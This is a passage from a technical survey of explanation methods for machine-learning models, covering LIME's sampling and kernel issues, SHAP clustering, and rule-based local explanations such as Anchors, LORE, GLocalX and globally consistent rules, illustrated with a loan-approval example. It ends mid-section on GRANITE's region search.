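A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to produce another decision. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant earned £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the model.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered instance x′ that gets the desired prediction y′ and stays close to the original x. It minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model, and raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies. This distance favours changing a few features over changing many slightly.

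The search starts from one person's values, so its result is specific to that person. For example, one member of group A has an income of 29,000 and a debt ratio of 60%, and another has an income of 12,000 and a debt ratio of 41%. Their scores and Shapley values are identical, but the first needs another 1,000 in income and the second needs to cut the debt ratio by one point. They could not both learn what to do from any statement about group A as a whole.

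Wachter and colleagues also tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The first results contained impossible values for race, such as 0.3 on a scale where 0 stood for white and 1 for black. After they restricted race to those two values, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, which is evidence that race affected those predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes one way to get a different decision and there may be others.

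### How the settings change the answer

The altered copies that LIME feeds to the model can be unlike any real instance. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed LIME's standard software for tabular data. The software divides each feature into four ranges with equal shares of the data, picks one range at random, and draws a value from it. It does this separately for each feature, so the copies lose the correlations between features. A copy could be a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's prediction for that impossible person would affect the explanation.

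The weighting is also much less local than the method's name suggests. A copy's weight depends only on how many of its features fall outside the instance's ranges. With the default kernel width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, a copy with every feature outside those ranges still gets about half the weight of a copy with none outside.

They also proved that the explanation depends only on which ranges the instance's values fall into. Suppose one income range runs from 24,000 to 36,000. Two heavily indebted applicants earning 29,000 and 31,000 would get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even though the bank's model scores one at 5% and the other at 95%. In effect, LIME already explains subgroups when it is used on tabular data, but the user hasn't chosen those subgroups and may not know their boundaries.

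Kernel width also greatly affects the explanation. In the loan example, a very wide kernel gives −62.5 for income and −27.5 for debt, while a very narrow one gives −90 and −55. The narrow figures are exactly what the applicant would gain by changing one feature and keeping the other. But a very narrow kernel can fail on real data. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) explained one instance from a wine dataset at three widths. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero, and the ranking of the features changed between 0.75 and 100. The zeros probably arose because there were too few close copies. With ten features in four ranges each, only about one copy in a million matches the instance on all ten, and a narrow kernel gives almost no weight to nearly all the others.

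OptiLIME describes a trade-off in which wider kernels give more stable explanations that fit the model less well. *BayLIME* (2020) reported that there was no effective method for finding the best kernel setting, and *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) still found no widely accepted criterion for choosing one.

According to *Green LIME* (2025), the most frequent criticism of LIME is that it gives different results when run twice on the same instance. This happens because each run fits its linear model to a different set of random copies. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and compared how the runs ranked the ten most important patches. Agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. That is fairly good, but two runs could well rank different patches second.

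SHAP can be much steadier. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP's attributions barely changed between runs on two tabular datasets. But steady attributions aren't necessarily correct. In the loan example, each of the two ways of calculating v(S) would give the same result on every run, yet the two results differ by more than six points per feature.

### Replies and repairs

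Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that weighting the copies makes LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but this looks optimistic given later evidence. Their suggestion that LIME measure how well its linear model fits the copies, and report this with the explanation, has held up better. Readers can use this measure to judge when not to rely on the explanation.

Garreau and von Luxburg provide a stronger defence by proving that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, so disagreement between runs depends largely on how many copies the user generates. For a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones in the limit, and features that the model never uses get a weight of zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the coefficients roughly track how fast the prediction changes with each feature. But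 Garreau and von Luxburg also found misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into boxes, as decision trees do. Generating more copies doesn't remove these artefacts, make the copies more realistic or help the user choose the width.

Another reply is that unstable explanations can be accurate. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may change abruptly between two similar instances, and faithful explanations should then change too. The more local the explanations are, the more often we should expect such changes. This can fairly defend different explanations for two similar applicants, but not different explanations for the same applicant when the method is run again, because the model hasn't changed.

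Researchers have proposed dozens of fixes for LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the problem they address. DLIME replaces random copies with real instances from the same cluster, S-LIME estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs, and OptiLIME picks a width that balances stability against fit. BayLIME adds prior knowledge to the linear model. It is hard to say which works best, because Knab and colleagues found that half of the methods they surveyed had no public code and that many papers compared their method only with the original LIME.

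Lundberg and Lee derived the weights from their three requirements, which leaves no kernel width to choose. But the resulting weights no longer measure closeness to the instance. With ten features, copies that keep one or nine of the instance's values each get 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. SHAP therefore explains one instance by comparing it with the whole dataset. This answers the applicant's question about a single decision, but the argument that models are simple in small neighbourhoods doesn't support SHAP's method.

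### Building an overall picture from single cases

Advocates of local explanations accept that someone has to judge the model as a whole. Wachter and colleagues even concede that large-scale statistics are likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions. To judge the whole model, advocates usually explain many predictions and then select, average or cluster the explanations.

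Ribeiro and colleagues' method, submodular pick, selects B explanations, where B is the number a person has time to read. The aim is to choose explanations that together show the most important features. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of instance i. The importance of feature j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), and a selection's score is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one chosen explanation. The method repeatedly adds the explanation that raises the score most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Unlike the guarantee for BETA, this rules out an empty selection, which would score zero.

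The researchers tested submodular pick on two versions of the newsgroup classifier. The original had 94.0% accuracy on the newsgroup test data but only 57.3% on new web pages about religion. A cleaned-up version had 88.6% and 69.0%, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant choosing the version that did worse on the new pages. Participants saw six documents with up to six highlighted words each. They picked the better classifier more often when the documents were chosen by submodular pick than when they were chosen at random.

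A set of chosen explanations is useful for spotting a bad feature but describes the model poorly. A feature counts as shown once it appears in any chosen explanation, even if it has the opposite effect on most other instances. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, raise the same objection as Lakkaraju and Caruana, that the reader can't tell which instances each chosen explanation covers.

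Averaging usually means taking the mean size of each feature's Shapley values across every explanation, ignoring their signs, and showing the result as a bar chart. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) simulated data in which an instance could get into one class by two opposite routes, either with a positive first feature and a negative second one, or the reverse. The bar chart correctly identified the two features but lost the main point, which was that there were two routes.

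### Clustering the explanations

Clustering can recover such routes. It treats each instance's attributions as a list of numbers and groups instances with similar lists, so each group contains instances that got their predictions for similar reasons. *SUBPLEX*, by Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2018), presents software for exploring such groups. They acknowledge that there are many ways to cluster a dataset and that finding the best one is hard.

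Ibrahim and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, called GAM. It ranks the features in each explanation by the size of their attributions, groups explanations with similar rankings, and represents each group by its most central member. They tested it on 2,000 artificial instances, half of which depended only on feature A and half only on feature B. GAM found groups of 953 and 1,047. When they changed the split to 75% and 25%, its groups held 72% and 28% of the instances.

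These results are good, but the problem was easy. On a mushroom dataset, the three groups had nearly the same top features, so dividing the data into groups added little. GAM also discards the sign of each attribution, so in the loan example it could group people the model rejected for low income with people it approved for high income, because income was the top feature for both.

Lin and Fukuyama compared how SHAP values cluster for a decision tree, XGBoost (an ensemble of trees) and a neural network. The raw simulated data showed no clusters, but the SHAP values from all three models formed the same four main clusters, including both routes into the shared class.

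The three models had similar accuracy, between 91% and 93%, on records of patients with and without Alzheimer's disease, but their clusters differed considerably. The tree's clusters followed its leaves. XGBoost produced several subgroups within each diagnosis. The neural network showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's, with healthy patients in a separate cluster. Part of the difference may be due to the data, since the neural network could use only the 737 patients with complete records, while the other models used all 2,422.

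Different models may well base their predictions on different features, so this isn't a failure of SHAP. But the clusters group patients by how a model makes its predictions, and these groups may not be types of patient. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that two clusters of Alzheimer's patients might benefit from different treatments, because XGBoost relied more on one cognitive test for the first cluster and on another for the second. That is a hypothesis at best, because the clusters show how XGBoost detected the disease, and an equally accurate model detected it without separating those patients.

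The study also found that a more accurate model can produce worse clusters. On handwritten digits, the neural network was the most accurate model at 98%, but its SHAP values separated only four of the ten digits. XGBoost was 96% accurate, and its SHAP values grouped far more clearly by digit. The neural network detects strokes wherever they occur, but SHAP scores individual pixels, so two images of the same digit can have very different SHAP values.

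### Local models that make the prediction themselves

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, object to explaining a black box after the fact. Their method fits a new linear model for each case and uses that model to make the prediction, so the explanation can't differ from the model. The fit gives more weight to training cases for which a black-box "teacher" predicts a similar outcome, and it pulls the local model towards the teacher's prediction for the case in question.

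In one test, the models predicted the fuel economy of 157 cars from eight features. The average squared error was 10.81 for a single linear model of all cars, 5.25 for the teacher and 5.59 for the local models. Across 17 benchmark datasets, the local models typically recovered 94% of the teacher's advantage over a single linear model, so using them in place of the teacher loses little accuracy. But each local model again used much of the data, with the typical car's model drawing on the equivalent of 141 of the 235 training cars. And although anyone can read the final model, the choice of those cars still depends on an opaque teacher.

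Craig and colleagues check how much a local model depends on chance by adding a little random noise to the fit and repeating it 100 times. For one mid-range car, weight stayed in the model every time, while horsepower stayed in 70 times. The check matters more when there are many features. In a study of breast cancer patients with 17,322 genes, the typical local model used 94 genes, but only about 15 of them stayed in more than 90% of the refits.

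The same refits test whether subgroups are stable:

1. Cluster the 157 cars by the coefficients of their local models. A standard score for how well clusters separate favoured three groups.
2. Cluster the cars into three groups again after each of the 100 noisy refits.
3. For every pair of cars, count how often they landed in the same group.
4. Use these counts to form the final three groups.

The useful features differed between the final groups. The number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, while engine displacement helped among the most efficient. The single linear model for all cars had used neither feature.

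This is better than trusting one clustering, but it is a limited test. The refits keep the teacher and each car's neighbours fixed, so they can't show whether the same groups would appear again with a new sample of cars or a different teacher. The final step also returns three groups even if the cars vary smoothly, and Craig and colleagues don't report how often pairs stayed together. It is also unsurprising that the groups run from inefficient to efficient cars, because two cars with the same predicted fuel economy share the same neighbours, so their local models should be similar almost by construction.

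### Clusters without stated conditions

A cluster of explanations is only a list of members. An application form is enough to place someone in group A, but placing a new applicant in a cluster requires running the model, calculating the attributions and comparing them with the existing clusters. The applicant can't do this, and neither can an auditor without access to the model.

Members of a cluster may also have little in common apart from their attributions. After clustering their simulated data, Lin and Fukuyama had to describe each cluster with a chart of its average feature values. That worked because each cluster had a simple pattern, such as two negative features. In a cluster of loan applicants, an average income of 27,000 could hide several people who earn 60,000, and it wouldn't show the income at which the explanation stops applying.

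An analyst can recover the conditions by fitting rules to the clusters, but those rules will misplace some members, adding to any error in the attributions and the clustering. The result is still a subgroup summary, and its coverage and precision must be checked. Anchors, LORE and GLocalX avoid this extra step by working with rules instead of attributions from the start.

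## Explaining one prediction with a rule that covers a group

A bank that rejects a member of group A could explain the decision with a rule. It could say that the model rejects nearly everyone with an income under 30,000 and a debt ratio above 40%, and that the applicant meets both conditions. This rule covers 200 people rather than just the applicant, but the applicant can at least check that the conditions apply. Several methods produce rules like this, and they differ in how they find the rule and which cases they check it against.

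### Reading the rule off a global rule set

The simplest method is to write a global rule set once and, for each prediction, report the rule that the instance satisfies.

Using a group's rule to explain one prediction is straightforward for a partition like the loan summary, but most rule sets need a default and a tie-break. An applicant who gets the default gets no reason. An applicant whose case needs the tie-break also satisfies the rule that wasn't applied, and could fairly ask why that rule doesn't count.

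Even in a partition, the rule can predict the wrong decision. The loan summary would give 75 of the rejected applicants a rule that predicts approval. The bank can hardly send them that rule as an explanation, so it would need another method for them.

A global rule, chosen to summarise a model, can also differ a lot from a local rule, chosen to explain the model's prediction for one person. Takemura and Inoue give an example of each for a model that predicts whether people in US census data earn more than $50,000. The global rule requires an age between 28 and 60, a capital gain above about $7,000 and a working week of no more than 89 hours. The local rule requires a working week of more than 30 hours, a husband or wife, some college education and one of five types of occupation. Both rules predict high earnings, but working hours are the only feature they share.

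In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, Moradi and Samwald (2020) tested how much accuracy this method loses. For each instance, they compared the MUSE rules it satisfied with a LIME explanation of up to ten features. They also tested their own method, which looks for combinations of values that are strongly associated with one prediction, even if the combinations are rare. The table shows how often each explanation, used as a predictor, matched the model. The first three rows are averages over three models.

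| Data | MUSE rules | LIME | Confident itemsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.4% | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| Criminal risk scores | 86.6% | 82.0% | 90.1% |
| Thyroid disease | 81.9% | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| Question topics (text) | 75.4% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Film reviews (text) | 72.2% | 84.0% | 89.1% |
| Spam messages (text) | 73.1% | 83.2% | 91.0% |

On two of the three tabular datasets, MUSE's global rules matched individual predictions better than the models LIME fitted to each one, so a local method isn't always more faithful to a single prediction. MUSE did badly on text because it builds conditions from frequent values, and the most frequent words are poor indicators of a text's topic. The text test was rather unfair, since Moradi and Samwald had to write their own version of MUSE for it.

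Confident itemsets also show the evidence for the second most likely class. For the question "Where is Mile High Stadium?", the scores for "where", "stadium" and the pair together add up to 2.555 for a location, while "mile" scores 0.666 for a number. The totals are hard to interpret, because "where" and "stadium" each count once alone and again as part of the pair. Still, 20 AI researchers and postgraduates rated the interpretability of these explanations 3.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.83 for LIME and 1.74 for MUSE.

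### Anchors: growing a rule around one instance

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, tried to fix a weakness in LIME, their own earlier method. LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad". Someone who applied that weight to a sentence with "not good" would predict the model's output wrongly, because the explanation doesn't show where the weight applies. *Anchors* instead gives the rule that if a sentence contains "not" and "bad", the model almost always predicts a positive review.

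Let x be the instance, f the model and A a rule that x satisfies. The precision of A is

prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for a random altered copy z that satisfies A

and A is an anchor if prec(A) is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. In tables, a copy keeps the values that the rule mentions and takes all its other values from one recorded instance. The search works as follows:

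1. Start with an empty rule, which covers everything.
2. Make candidates by adding one condition that is true of the instance.
3. Run the model on altered copies to estimate each candidate's precision. A bandit algorithm, which decides where the next trial will be most informative, spends most of the copies on the candidates that are hardest to rank.
4. Keep the ten best candidates and extend each by another condition.
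5. Whenever a candidate's precision is above τ with 95% confidence, record it as an anchor. Drop candidates that cover less than the best anchor so far, since further conditions can't increase their coverage.
6. When no candidates remain, return the anchor with the highest coverage.

This example uses a rejected member of group A and a threshold of 90%, and assumes that the model treats altered copies as it treats real members of each group. If the copies keep only the low income, 30% of them will have heavy debts, and the model will reject 56.5% of all the copies. If they keep only the heavy debts, it will reject 32%. If they keep both, it will reject 95%, which is above the threshold, so the anchor is the definition of group A.

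Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets with three types of model each. On test instances that satisfied an anchor, its prediction was right between 93% and 99.7% of the time, compared with 66% to 81% for LIME explanations applied to every test instance. But the average anchor covered only between 1% and 29% of test instances. When the researchers restricted LIME to confident predictions, with cutoffs tuned on the test data until it was as precise as the anchors, LIME covered more instances than the anchors in five of the nine comparisons. No real user could tune it that way. The advantage of an anchor is therefore that the reader knows when it applies, rather than that it covers more instances.

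Anchors are least useful for borderline predictions. The model gave one man in the census data a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor had nine of the twelve possible conditions, including his race, his country and his low capital losses. Such a rule covers hardly anyone else and mostly shows that the prediction was borderline. This limitation matters because an applicant who was narrowly rejected probably has more reason than most to ask for an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be better in such cases.

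### LORE: a local tree with counter-rules

An anchor gives the rejected applicant no hint about what to change. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, add this with a method called LORE:

1. Make copies of the instance and let them evolve for ten generations. In each one, the program swaps values between copies, changes some at random and keeps the copies that score best.
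2. For half of the copies, the score is [f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x], where a bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. This favours close neighbours with the same prediction. The other half use [f(z) ≠ f(x)] as the first term and become close neighbours with the opposite prediction.
3. Fit a decision tree to all the neighbours, about 1,000 in total.
4. Report the path that the instance follows through the tree as the rule.
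5. Among paths that lead to the other prediction, find those with the fewest conditions that the instance fails, and report them as counter-rules.

In the paper's example, the model rejects a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule for this rejection is "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900". Four paths in the tree lead to approval. The clerk fails one condition on two of these paths and two conditions on the other two, so LORE reports the first two: an income above 900 with the same job, or a different type of job.

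Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE, which builds a separate tree for each person, with a single tree for all the data. On criminal risk scores, LORE's tree matched the model's prediction for the instance being explained 94.2% of the time, against 90.2% for the single tree. On German credit records, the figures were 92.5% and 88.0%. LORE's rules were also shorter, because its trees had about five levels, while the single tree had twelve for the risk scores and six for the credit records.

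The counter-rules were much less reliable. LORE turns each one into a specific changed instance, and the model's prediction matched the tree's for only 59% of these. An applicant who followed the advice exactly would often be rejected again. Part of the reason may be that LORE makes the smallest change that crosses the tree's boundary, so the advice can fail if that boundary is even slightly misplaced. Moving well past the boundary would presumably be safer.

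### Merging local rules into a global set

A LORE rule covers everyone who satisfies its conditions, but LORE fits it only to close neighbours of one instance. GLocalX applies such rules more widely, following a "local-first" plan that Pedreschi (2018) proposed in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*. The plan is to explain many instances separately, then merge the explanations into a description of the whole model.

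Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start with one LORE rule per instance and repeatedly merge the two most similar sets of rules. Similarity is the number of instances that both sets cover, divided by the number that at least one covers. There are two ways to merge:

- If two rules make the same prediction, GLocalX joins them. It widens the range on each feature they share and drops any feature that only one of them uses. "Age at least 50 and office clerk: deny" and "age at least 40: deny" become "age at least 40: deny".
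- If they make different predictions for the same instance, GLocalX keeps the more faithful rule and cuts the other back to reduce the overlap.

GLocalX accepts a merge only if it improves a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. At the end, it discards the least faithful rules.

Joining rules can lose a lot of precision. Suppose one local rule rejects people with low incomes and heavy debts, and another rejects people with low incomes and less than a year in their job. The joined rule rejects everyone with a low income, but the model rejects only 230 of those 300 applicants. The score is meant to block bad merges, but a person whose local rule is merged into a broader one still gets a less accurate explanation, as Setzu and colleagues acknowledge.

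Pooling the local rules without merging them worked badly. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, all 1,515 local rules together had a fidelity of 62.7%, while GLocalX reached 75.9% with three rules. For a random forest on the same data, the pooled rules had a fidelity of 65.8%, while GLocalX reached 87.0% with six rules. Each pooled rule was fitted near one person, so this is fairly direct evidence that a rule's conditions can cover people for whom the rule doesn't hold.

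In eight tests on four datasets, GLocalX had a fidelity of 76% to 91% with 2 to 26 rules. A decision tree at most four levels deep, fitted directly to the model's predictions, used 24 to 30 rules and had higher fidelity in four tests and lower fidelity in the other four. Using thousands of local explanations therefore produced shorter rule sets but no clear gain in fidelity. Setzu and colleagues didn't test a shallower tree. GLocalX is more attractive when an auditor has local explanations but no data. When artificial data replaced the real records, its fidelity fell by at most about three points.

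The merged rules can still be confusing to read. In one published set of six, the fourth rule covers everyone that the fifth and sixth cover. The set also predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend. The averages that Setzu and colleagues report for the two groups suggest that the labels are swapped.

A newer method, *CFIRE* (2025), starts from the features that local explanations mark as important. It finds sets of features that are often important together and builds rules from only those features. Its tests used 50 accurate models per task to check that the method doesn't depend on which of several equally good models it explains.

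### Rules with no exceptions in the records

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that its model rejected them for having too many open accounts, but someone with just as many accounts got a loan. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, wanted to rule out this kind of inconsistency. For one applicant with a high predicted risk of default, their method's explanation was that the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people in the records who had an external risk estimate below 63 and were using more than 73% of their revolving credit.

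Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, develop the method in full. A rule is consistent for an instance if it meets two requirements:

- The instance satisfies all its conditions.
- Every record that satisfies them has the same prediction as the instance.

To find the shortest consistent rule, list the conditions that are true of the instance, since no others are allowed. Then take the records with a different prediction. The rule must exclude each of them, so for each one it needs at least one condition that the record fails. Every condition therefore excludes a certain set of records, and the task is to exclude them all with as few conditions as possible. This is the minimum set cover problem, a classic of computer science. Let b_p be 1 if the rule uses condition p and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to

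minimise Σ b_p, subject to Σ b_p · [record i fails p] ≥ 1 for every record i with a different prediction

where both sums run over the conditions that are true of the instance.

Here is an invented case small enough to solve by hand. Record 1 is the applicant who wants an explanation.

| Record | Income under 30,000 | Debt ratio above 40% | Under two years in job | Rents | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
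| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | reject |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | reject |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | reject |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 5 | yes | no | no | yes | approve |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | approve |

All four conditions are true of record 1, and the rule must exclude records 4, 5 and 6. Low income excludes 4 and 6. Heavy debt excludes 5 and 6. A short time in the job excludes only 5, and renting excludes only 4. No single condition excludes all three, so the shortest rule has at least two. Three pairs work:

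- Low income and heavy debt, which covers records 1, 2 and 3.
- Low income and a short time in the job, which covers 1 and 3.
- Heavy debt and renting, which covers 1 and 2.

The first pair has the highest coverage, so it is the natural choice. For numerical features, the method first sets each cutoff at the applicant's value and finds the fewest features the rule needs. It then loosens the cutoffs to cover more records without including any that have a different prediction.

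Short rules and high coverage can conflict, because two loose conditions may exclude the same unwanted records as one strict condition while covering more people. Users can limit the rule's length and maximize coverage within that limit, or subtract a penalty from coverage for each condition, such as ten records.

Set cover is NP-hard, but standard solvers could handle it here. In the 2019 version of their paper, Rudin and Shaposhnik generated 394,940 rules for several types of model, using 9,871 credit applications. With features split into ranges, the rules had fewer than three conditions and covered 778 records on average. Allowing about one more condition raised average coverage by roughly 300 records.

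Coverage varied widely around these averages, and about a tenth of the rules covered no more than 17 records. If a rule has no exceptions among n randomly chosen records, its true exception rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the usual 95% limit. That is 0.4% for 700 records but 16% for 17. Both figures are too low, because the method picks rules for having no exceptions in these records.

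One approved applicant among 200 is enough to make a rejection rule inconsistent. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) therefore proposes q-consistent rules, which allow some exceptions so that they can cover more records. A rule is q-consistent if at least a share q of the records it covers have the same prediction as the instance being explained. "Reject group A" has 10 exceptions among 200 applicants, so it is q-consistent for q = 0.95 but not consistent. Under such a rule, however, a rejected applicant may again find someone in the group who got a loan.

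### Altered copies and recorded cases

A q-consistent rule with q = 0.95 is much like an anchor with a 95% threshold, except that the 95% is a share of recorded cases rather than of altered copies. In the loan example, the model rejects 76.7% of the recorded applicants with low incomes but only 56.5% of the copies that keep a low income, because the copies break the link between low income and heavy debt.

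*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) criticises all available local explainers for relying on artificial samples, which can lead them to misdescribe the model. Consistent rules and confident itemsets are exceptions. They need only the records and the model's predictions for them, so an auditor who can't run the model can still use them. A customer also can't refute a consistent rule with a past case.

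A rule that is consistent with every existing record may still fail for a new applicant. An anchor is meant to hold for new cases too, provided that they resemble the copies it was tested on. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, anchors' average precision on real test instances was at least 93% in all nine comparisons. Because this is an average, a particular applicant could still get a rule that holds only for unrealistic copies.

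### Whether a true statement about a group explains the decision

Suppose the model behind the six records rejects people who have both a low income and heavy debts, and uses no other information. "Low income and a short time in the job" is still a consistent rule, because only records 1 and 3 fit it and both also have heavy debts. An applicant given this rule might change nothing and wait two years, but the model would still reject them.

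Testing the rule on altered copies would reveal the mistake. If copies of record 1 keep the low income and the short time in the job but take their other values from a random record, four out of six will have heavy debts. The model will reject only those, so the rule's precision is 67%, too low for an anchor. Mixing values from different records makes the copies unrealistic and therefore suspect, but it also separates a feature the model uses from one that merely occurs alongside it.

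Rudin and Shaposhnik accept the objection. They write that a rule about the length of a person's credit history can be true whether or not the model uses that feature, and they call their rules "summary-explanations" so that readers don't mistake them for descriptions of the model's calculation. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their rules show useful patterns but do not explain the model's computations.

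This reply is honest, and it was adequate for their own entry in the credit contest because their model was readable. An applicant could look at the calculation itself and use the rule as a short supplement. The reply is less adequate when the model is opaque and the applicant gets only the rule. The rule then shows that the model treated similar people the same way, which matters to someone who suspects unequal treatment, but it doesn't show why the model treats those people that way or what the applicant could change.

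### Starting from a partly described applicant

REASONX, the tool developed by State and colleagues, can start from an incomplete instance, whereas all the methods so far start from a complete one and end with a group. Their example is a small decision tree that classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the degrees added by a heater is between 0 and 100. Most explanation tools need both numbers. Given only a room temperature of −10, REASONX can derive that the tree predicts "liquid" whenever the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

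A partly described instance is a subgroup, because it stands for every instance that fits the description. With State and colleagues' method, a loan officer could enter an income of 25,000, leave the debt ratio open, and learn where the decision changes. Users can also add background knowledge, such as the fact that age cannot decrease, and use one answer in the next question. Of the 17 methods that State and colleagues compare, including Anchors, LORE and GLocalX, theirs is the only one that accepts incomplete instances.

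REASONX can do this because it works on decision trees, whose paths translate directly into linear inequalities. For any other model it needs a surrogate tree, which State and colleagues have to assume is faithful. If the surrogate were the three-line loan summary, REASONX would report to the officer that applicants with an income of 25,000 are approved up to a debt ratio of 40% and rejected above it. Across all incomes under 30,000, that rule is wrong for 50 of the 300 applicants.

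## The case for regions in which one explanation fits every member

Most of the rules described so far group people by the model's prediction, but two people can get the same prediction for different reasons. One can instead group people for whom the model uses the features in the same way, so that one explanation fits all of them.

Regions in which one explanation fits every member fall partway along the scale that Meng and colleagues describe, which runs from one region for all the data to one region per instance. An analyst should divide the data where the model's behaviour changes, and stop once a single explanation is accurate for every instance in each region. In their example, a model predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have it. For young patients with many affected relatives, a small change in either feature could change the prediction. For other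 young or middle-aged patients, only a small change in age could do so, and for older patients neither could. A global average shows that age matters more but hides these three patterns.

### Why attribution methods disagree

Regions may also help when attribution methods give different explanations of the same prediction, as they often do. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they had run into this problem in their daily work.

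Herbinger and colleagues, who developed the GRANITE method, trace the disagreement to two choices. One is how to credit interactions, which occur when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A feature's pure effect is the change in the prediction when its value is the first thing we learn about an instance, and its full effect is the change when its value is the last thing we learn. Shapley values average over every order and fall in between, so Herbinger and colleagues call them partial effects.

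The other choice is how to fill in the features we haven't learned yet. In the loan example, two ways of doing this produced two sets of Shapley values. Marginal methods draw the missing values from the whole dataset, while conditional methods draw them only from instances that match the feature values we already know.

For a member of group A in the simplified loan model, the two choices give six different answers, in percentage points:

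| Credit for interactions | Low income, conditional | Low income, marginal | Heavy debt, conditional | Heavy debt, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | −50.2 | −30.0 | −38.5 | −5.5 |
| Partial (Shapley) | −40.1 | −46.5 | −28.4 | −22.0 |
| Full | −30.0 | −63.0 | −18.3 | −38.5 |

None of these figures is a mistake, because each row and column is for a slightly different question. But if one analyst told an applicant that they lost 5.5 points because of heavy debt, and another said 38.5, the applicant would reasonably suspect that one of the analysts was wrong.

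The disagreement disappears if we look only at the 300 applicants with low incomes. Their average score is 23.3%, and heavy debt lowers it to 5%. Since they are all below the income cutoff, income can't explain any difference between their scores. All six calculations now give −18.3 percentage points for heavy debt and zero for low income.

### A worked example with four features

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate both sources of disagreement with the model f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄. X₁ follows a bell curve centred on zero. X₂ and X₃ are each equally likely to be 1 or −1. X₄ follows a bell curve centred on the value of X₃, so the two tend to be high or low together.

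Suppose X₁ is 2. The first term of the model is then 6 if X₂ is 1 and −6 if X₂ is −1, which averages to zero. The same happens for every value of X₁:

| Region | Pure effect of X₁ | Full effect of X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 0 | 3x₁x₂ |
| X₂ = 1 | 3x₁ | 3x₁ |
| X₂ = −1 | −3x₁ | −3x₁ |

The pure effect over all the data, seen alone, suggests that the model ignores X₁. Yet for an instance with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1, the Shapley value of X₁ is 3, because Shapley values split the 6 evenly between the two features. Dividing the data on X₂ removes this conflict and simplifies the explanation, because the model in each half is just a sum of separate effects.

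X₄ has no interactions, but the methods still give different effects for it. The marginal effect is 2x₄, as the formula suggests. The conditional effect has an extra term because X₄ is informative about X₃. If X₄ is 1, there is about an 88% chance that X₃ is 1, so the expected value of X₃ is about 0.76. The conditional effect is therefore about 2.76, while the marginal effect is 2. Splitting the data by X₃ removes the extra term because every member of a region then has the same X₃. Four regions, one for each combination of X₂ and X₃, remove both kinds of disagreement.

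A search algorithm is needed only when the formula is unknown. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), which introduced a forerunner of GRANITE called GADGET, tested a similar case on a neural network trained on 500 simulated instances. The effect of one feature changed from positive to negative when a second feature fell below zero, so the first feature's average curve was nearly flat. GADGET split the data once, close to zero on the second feature, and recovered the two opposite slopes.

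### How GRANITE chooses the regions

GRANITE needs a measure of how much two explanations disagree in a region. Let φ₁(i) and φ₂(i) be the attributions that two methods give to feature i, calculated only from data in the region Ω. The regional disagreement is

R(Ω) = the average over instances in Ω of Σᵢ ℓ(φ₁(i) − φ₂(i))

where the sum runs over the features, and ℓ is usually the square or the absolute value. The aim is to find the partition with the lowest total disagreement. In the worked example, the squared disagreement between pure and full effects is 18 over all the data, with 9 coming from X₁ and 9 from X₂. A split on X₂ reduces it to zero in both halves, while a split on X₃ leaves it at 18 in each.

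The number of possible partitions is infinite, so GRANITE grows a decision tree instead of searching them all:

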